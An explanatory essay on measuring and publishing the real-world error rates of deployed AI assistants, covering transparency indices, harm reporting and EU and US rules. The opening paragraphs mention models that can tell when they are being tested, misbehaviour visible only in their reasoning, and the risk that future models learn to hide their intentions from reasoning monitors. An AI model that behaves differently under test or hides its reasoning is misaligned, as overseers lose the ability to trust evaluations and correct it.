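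The bias can go either way, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Grading ordinary answers after the fact is better, because a model has no information, while answering, about which of 10 million answers the company will later sample. Deployment simulation has a similar advantage, because GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

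Later grading still misses misbehaviour that doesn't show in the answer. Graders can find some of it only by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI warns that reading the reasoning may stop working if future models' reasoning becomes harder to understand or if they learn to hide their intentions.

### Publishing how well models follow their rules

Some AI companies publish a *model spec*, a document that describes how their models should behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, Chan calls for developers to publish how well their models follow these documents after release. They could do this in regular reports, updated system cards or live dashboards, with separate results for each rule. They would also list serious violations in one place and describe how bad each was, how they investigated it and what they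 changed.

The proposal would help most with advice, where there is no agreed answer. A written rule defines the event, so a grader can check whether the model followed the rule even if nobody knows the best advice.

Chan acknowledges that readers may not know how to interpret 95% adherence, or whether 98% is meaningfully better. Chan also notes that different developers' figures may not be comparable even when their rules look the same, and that pressure to score well could lead developers to write vaguer rules or drop the difficult ones.

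The choice of denominator could also mislead readers, as it did with Finley's tornadoes. If a rule about medical emergencies applies to one conversation in a thousand, a model that always ignored it would still follow its rules in 99.9% of conversations. The developer should count only the conversations in which the rule applied, and graders would have to find those first.

### Collecting reports of harm

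Medicine and aviation have long used *adverse event reporting*, in which companies, professionals or the public report harm to a central body. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar system for AI after comparing 11 existing ones. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other companies could voluntarily report less severe ones. They argue that requiring more would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. Each report is triggered by an event, so companies have less discretion than when they assess their own risks.

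Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) makes a related proposal for faults that outsiders discover, including those that haven't yet hurt anyone. It describes a standard reporting form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass reports on. The centre would be useful because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others too.

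These systems can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for and cases too rare for a random sample. But they depend on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to the AI system and reporting it, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. They also don't provide rates of harm. If reports double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or users may have become more willing to report. The federal crash reports for self-driving cars also lack a measure of use, which Waymo provides for its own cars by publishing their mileage.

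Reports and random samples are more useful together. Suppose investigators confirm 30 reports of serious harm from the invented assistant's month. Then at least 30 cases occurred, and the sample suggests there were no more than about 15,000. This range is very wide, but the company could lower the upper limit by grading more answers, and a duty to report severe events would probably raise the lower limit.

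## Why AI developers do not publish comparable figures

Unlike the invented company, no large AI developer seems to publish a monthly error rate with a sample size, a baseline and a count of serious harms. Surveys of what developers disclose find that they are especially secretive about what happens after a model's release. Their reasons are harder to establish, because they rarely explain them in detail.

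### What the surveys found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used in training. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

Scores were especially low for how people use the models (25% of the available points) and for the models' impact (29%). No company gave detailed usage statistics for its flagship model, so readers cannot calculate failure rates from reports of AI failures.

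None of the 100 indicators covers how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, so a developer could score 100 without publishing an error rate for its product. The index is good evidence of secrecy about related matters, but it doesn't directly measure whether developers publish reliability figures.

For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations disclose. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, developers report cases of child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

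The Future of Life Institute published a newer index in July 2026, which Krishan (2026) describes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The index grades nine companies on safety more broadly, so it can't show whether transparency has changed since 2025.

### How much did transparency fall?

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Between the two editions, Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter, and of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only 9 are unchanged. The companies changed too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored in the bottom half.

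The published scores are enough for a rough estimate of how much the change of companies matters:

| | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| Companies scored in both years, 2024 | 9 | about 55 |
| The same companies, 2025 | 9 | 49 |
| Everyone scored in 2025 | 13 | 41 |

Only about 6 points of the 17-point drop come from lower scores at companies included both times. The rest comes from newcomers that scored low and the departure of five companies that had scored well. The 6-point figure is uncertain because the indicators changed and the index has not recalculated its earlier scores, whereas the National Hurricane Center recalculates its own.

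The changes in the nine companies' scores also varied widely around the average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other seven lost an average of about 15 points. Mistral lost 37, possibly in part because it didn't submit a report in 2025 and the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

Changes in individual companies' disclosures are better evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies also became less willing to take part, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

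### Is reliability too hard to measure?

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the practical obstacles that practitioners see but doesn't estimate how much each one matters. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies.

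Many participants complained that there are no accepted standards for monitoring AI after release, and one said that it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". The lack of standards is a good explanation for why two companies' figures would not be comparable, but a poor one for why a company publishes none. The Weather Bureau began verifying its rain forecasts nationwide without a universally accepted score, and meteorologists still don't have one. In August 2025, OpenAI published a chart of errors in ChatGPT traffic, so at least one developer had a method it considered good enough to publish.

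Establishing the truth is a more serious obstacle. One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes correct answers for checking a deployed system as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". How costly depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to check an answer and charges $100 an hour:

| Purpose | Answers checked each month | Monthly cost |
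|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall error rate to within about 1 point | 2,000 | $100,000 |
| Rule out a serious harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers | 300,000 | $15 million |

Monthly checks of the overall error rate would cost $1.2 million a year, which would matter to a small company. IBM told the index that developing its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total. The largest developers could easily afford the checks, so cost is a weak explanation for the missing overall error rates, but it is a good one for the missing rates of rare harms. AI graders would make both kinds of rate cheaper to measure, although people would still have to recheck some of the graders' work. Much personal advice could not be checked adequately on any budget.

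### Private conversations and rapid releases

Privacy needn't stop developers from publishing counts of right and wrong answers. Partnership on AI concluded that companies that host their own services can study how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Anthropic has published findings from one million consumer conversations. Publishing counts would reveal less about individual users than an analysis of what they talk about.

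Business customers are a harder case. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that privacy commitments to these customers may prevent developers from sharing information. Some developers also don't have the conversations, because anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computers. IBM and Writer reported to the index that they lack information about how the businesses that deploy their models use them. For these products, the company that runs the model would have to do the verification. Privacy is a much weaker excuse for a developer with its own popular chatbot.

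Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned the pace of new releases. Frequent releases make lasting standards hard to write, and a published figure soon describes an old model. Developers can still measure reliability, because a popular assistant answers enough questions in a day to supply a sample of 2,000. Weather models also change, so forecasters score them continually.

Developers used to report environmental costs in more detail, which is further evidence that difficulty is only part of the explanation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rated 186 reports that developers published when they released models, giving each report 0 to 3 points for its detail on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later.

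The two quarters include different companies and only 15 models between them, but some individual companies show the same decline. Google got 3 points on environmental costs for its GLaM model in 2021 and none for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Google can almost certainly still measure its electricity use, and Meta still got 3 points for Llama 4.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers. One explained the missing environmental figures by saying that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or regulation requires them. The researchers don't treat these interviews as representative, and the questions were about social impact, not error rates. Still, a developer that avoids publishing its electricity use for fear of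 looking bad would probably be at least as reluctant to publish how often its product is wrong.

### What companies say for themselves

Developers most often cite trade secrets as their reason for not publishing. Anthropic's entry describes the information for 27 of the index's 100 indicators as proprietary and withheld to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 30 indicators and sometimes gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that rivals could combine the amount of computing power used in training with other details to work out how Google builds its models.

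The risk of helping competitors is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods secret, but it hardly applies to error rates. Knowing that an assistant gets 6% of answers wrong tells a competitor almost nothing about how to build one. A detailed breakdown might reveal which kinds of customers a company has, so a developer could fairly object to publishing error rates for 200 categories, but it could still publish them for ten.

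Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted neither took part nor received a score. Two didn't reply. Of those that declined, one said its team was too busy, another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and a third said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The last reason is odd, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

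### Lawsuits, bad press and lost sales

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers who report risks could expose themselves to lawsuits from people those risks have harmed. A published error rate could help a plaintiff argue that the company knew its product was often wrong, but it could also help the company show that it had warned users.

Experts disagree about whether reporting incidents would do more to expose AI companies to lawsuits or to protect them. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that reporting incidents to a federal database could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants such a database, replies that taking part would give companies evidence that they had acted responsibly. Neither cites a case in which reporting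 has led to a lawsuit or helped defeat one. Fear of lawsuits may well influence company lawyers, but there is little evidence of how large the legal risk is.

The evidence that commercial incentives matter is better. In the index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 tested the models' risks before release and published the results at release. Both kinds of test are expensive and imperfect, and both become outdated with each new model. The most obvious difference is that good capability results help to sell the model.

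In theory, competition could still push companies to publish their error rates. Suppose three companies' assistants are wrong 4%, 6% and 8% of the time, and customers assume that any company that publishes nothing has the average rate of 6%. The company with the 4% rate gains by publishing it. Customers should then assume that the two silent companies average 7%, so the company with the 6% rate gains by publishing too. Customers can then guess that the third company is silent because its rate is the highest.

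AI developers probably don't publish comparable figures because customers can't interpret them. An assistant with a 4% error rate may get easier questions than its competitors, and a company that publishes no error rate may never have measured it. The first company to publish would therefore gain little from a good result, and would invite bad headlines, because a 4% error rate on 10 million answers a month means 400,000 wrong answers.

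A common scorer could change this by making the figures comparable. In the same article, Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. He points to aviation, where the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. Careful developers should therefore want a common scorer, though each would probably prefer to see its own results first.

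### The middle of the table and IBM's 95

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the most influential developers, belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, and all had middling scores, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

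This account fits the scores, but several others would too. The five companies have similar products and legal worries, which could produce similar scores even if none of them cared about its rank. Their scores also changed by very different amounts between 2024 and 2025, from a loss of 2 points at Amazon to a loss of 29 at Meta. A drop as large as Meta's would have been a considerable risk for a company trying to stay out of the bottom group.

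The comparison by type of customer is more informative:

| Main customers | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 |

A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. Few people who use a chatbot at home would ask. Wan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the gap between developers that sell to businesses and those that sell to consumers. IBM, which is in the business group, advertises its models on the basis of trust. But that group has only four members, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, below Google's 41.

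IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, and it shows that at least one company can be open. IBM disclosed its training data sources, computing power and costs, all of which other companies treat as secrets. However, IBM may have less to lose, since it doesn't run one of the leading chatbots. Part of its score also reflects the effort it put into its answers, which closely followed the format of the researchers' examples. Companies could also earn some points by explaining that another company held the information.

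IBM's 95 is a score for transparency, not verification. The company's report includes safety test results, such as 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, where higher is better. Other developers put the same kind of figures in system cards. These results don't measure how often a Granite model gives a bank's customer a wrong answer.

### What Google's hurricane model rules out

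Google gave reasons to the index for keeping information secret, yet the National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of Google DeepMind's hurricane model alongside those of its own forecasters. Since Google accepts public scoring for one AI product but doesn't offer it for another, comparing the two products is a useful way to test the explanations.

The centre needs only the forecasts to calculate the errors, not details of how DeepMind trained the model, so trade secrets can't be the main obstacle. The centre scores whatever forecasts the model produces that season, so rapid change can't be the main obstacle either. The centre also published that DeepMind's wind forecasts for the eastern Pacific were worse than the official ones at every lead time, so an unwillingness to risk bad results in public doesn't fully explain the lack of comparable figures.

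The work of establishing what actually happened remains a good explanation. Forecasters already reconstruct every storm's path for their own purposes, so scoring one more model takes almost no extra work. Privacy also remains a good explanation, because hurricane forecasts don't contain personal information such as medical histories, while conversations with AI systems can. A public body had also set the rules before DeepMind began forecasting hurricanes, so Google didn't have to design a method and defend it against accusations of bias.

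Companies also have less incentive to publish such figures for a chatbot than for a weather model. Hurricane forecasters are expert customers who compare models on identical cases, and a company that wants them to rely on its model has to let them check it. These forecasters also issue the official forecast, so the public is less likely to blame Google for a bad one. People choosing a chatbot have no such comparison to consult, and they tend to blame the company whose name is on the product for its errors.

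This is only one model from one company, and it did well, so the example is little evidence of how Google would have reacted to bad results. Public scoring isn't automatic even in meteorology, where no private company had joined the WP-MIP comparison of weather models when its first results came out.

The evidence suggests that developers do not publish overall error rates for popular chatbots mainly because doing so brings little reward and there is no common scorer to make the rates comparable. Rare harms, errors in personal advice and errors by models that run on customers' own computers would still be hard to measure even if every developer wanted to publish figures.

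### What laws and voluntary commitments require

The 1993 law that requires American hurricane forecasters to report their performance against targets applies only to federal agencies. The main rules for AI developers are about severe risks.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by some other means. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Meta had not.

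The code's chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks developers to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, providing incident report forms, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. A developer could use the same data to estimate an error rate. However, the monitoring is meant to detect *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers such as harmful manipulation, and a 12% error rate on tax questions would probably not count as one.

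The code borrows some good practices from verification. Developers must define in advance which levels of risk they would accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But each developer chooses its own levels and may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of giving a probability.

Developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Random selection prevents a company from showing only its best answers, but five examples are too few to estimate a failure rate. If a model failed on 20% of inputs, five random examples would include no failures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

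Much of this information goes to officials. Developers send their safety and security reports to the AI Office. The AI Office and companies that build on a model can also request its technical documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code encourages developers to consider publishing that documentation, but Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, say that the AI Act requires little public transparency from developers. The code also leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, so counts from different companies may not be comparable.

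California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also focuses on severe dangers. It requires disclosures about catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, which do not include ordinary wrong answers.

In the United States as a whole, the newest commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor could check an error rate, but none of the commitments that Reuters described requires a company to calculate or publish one.
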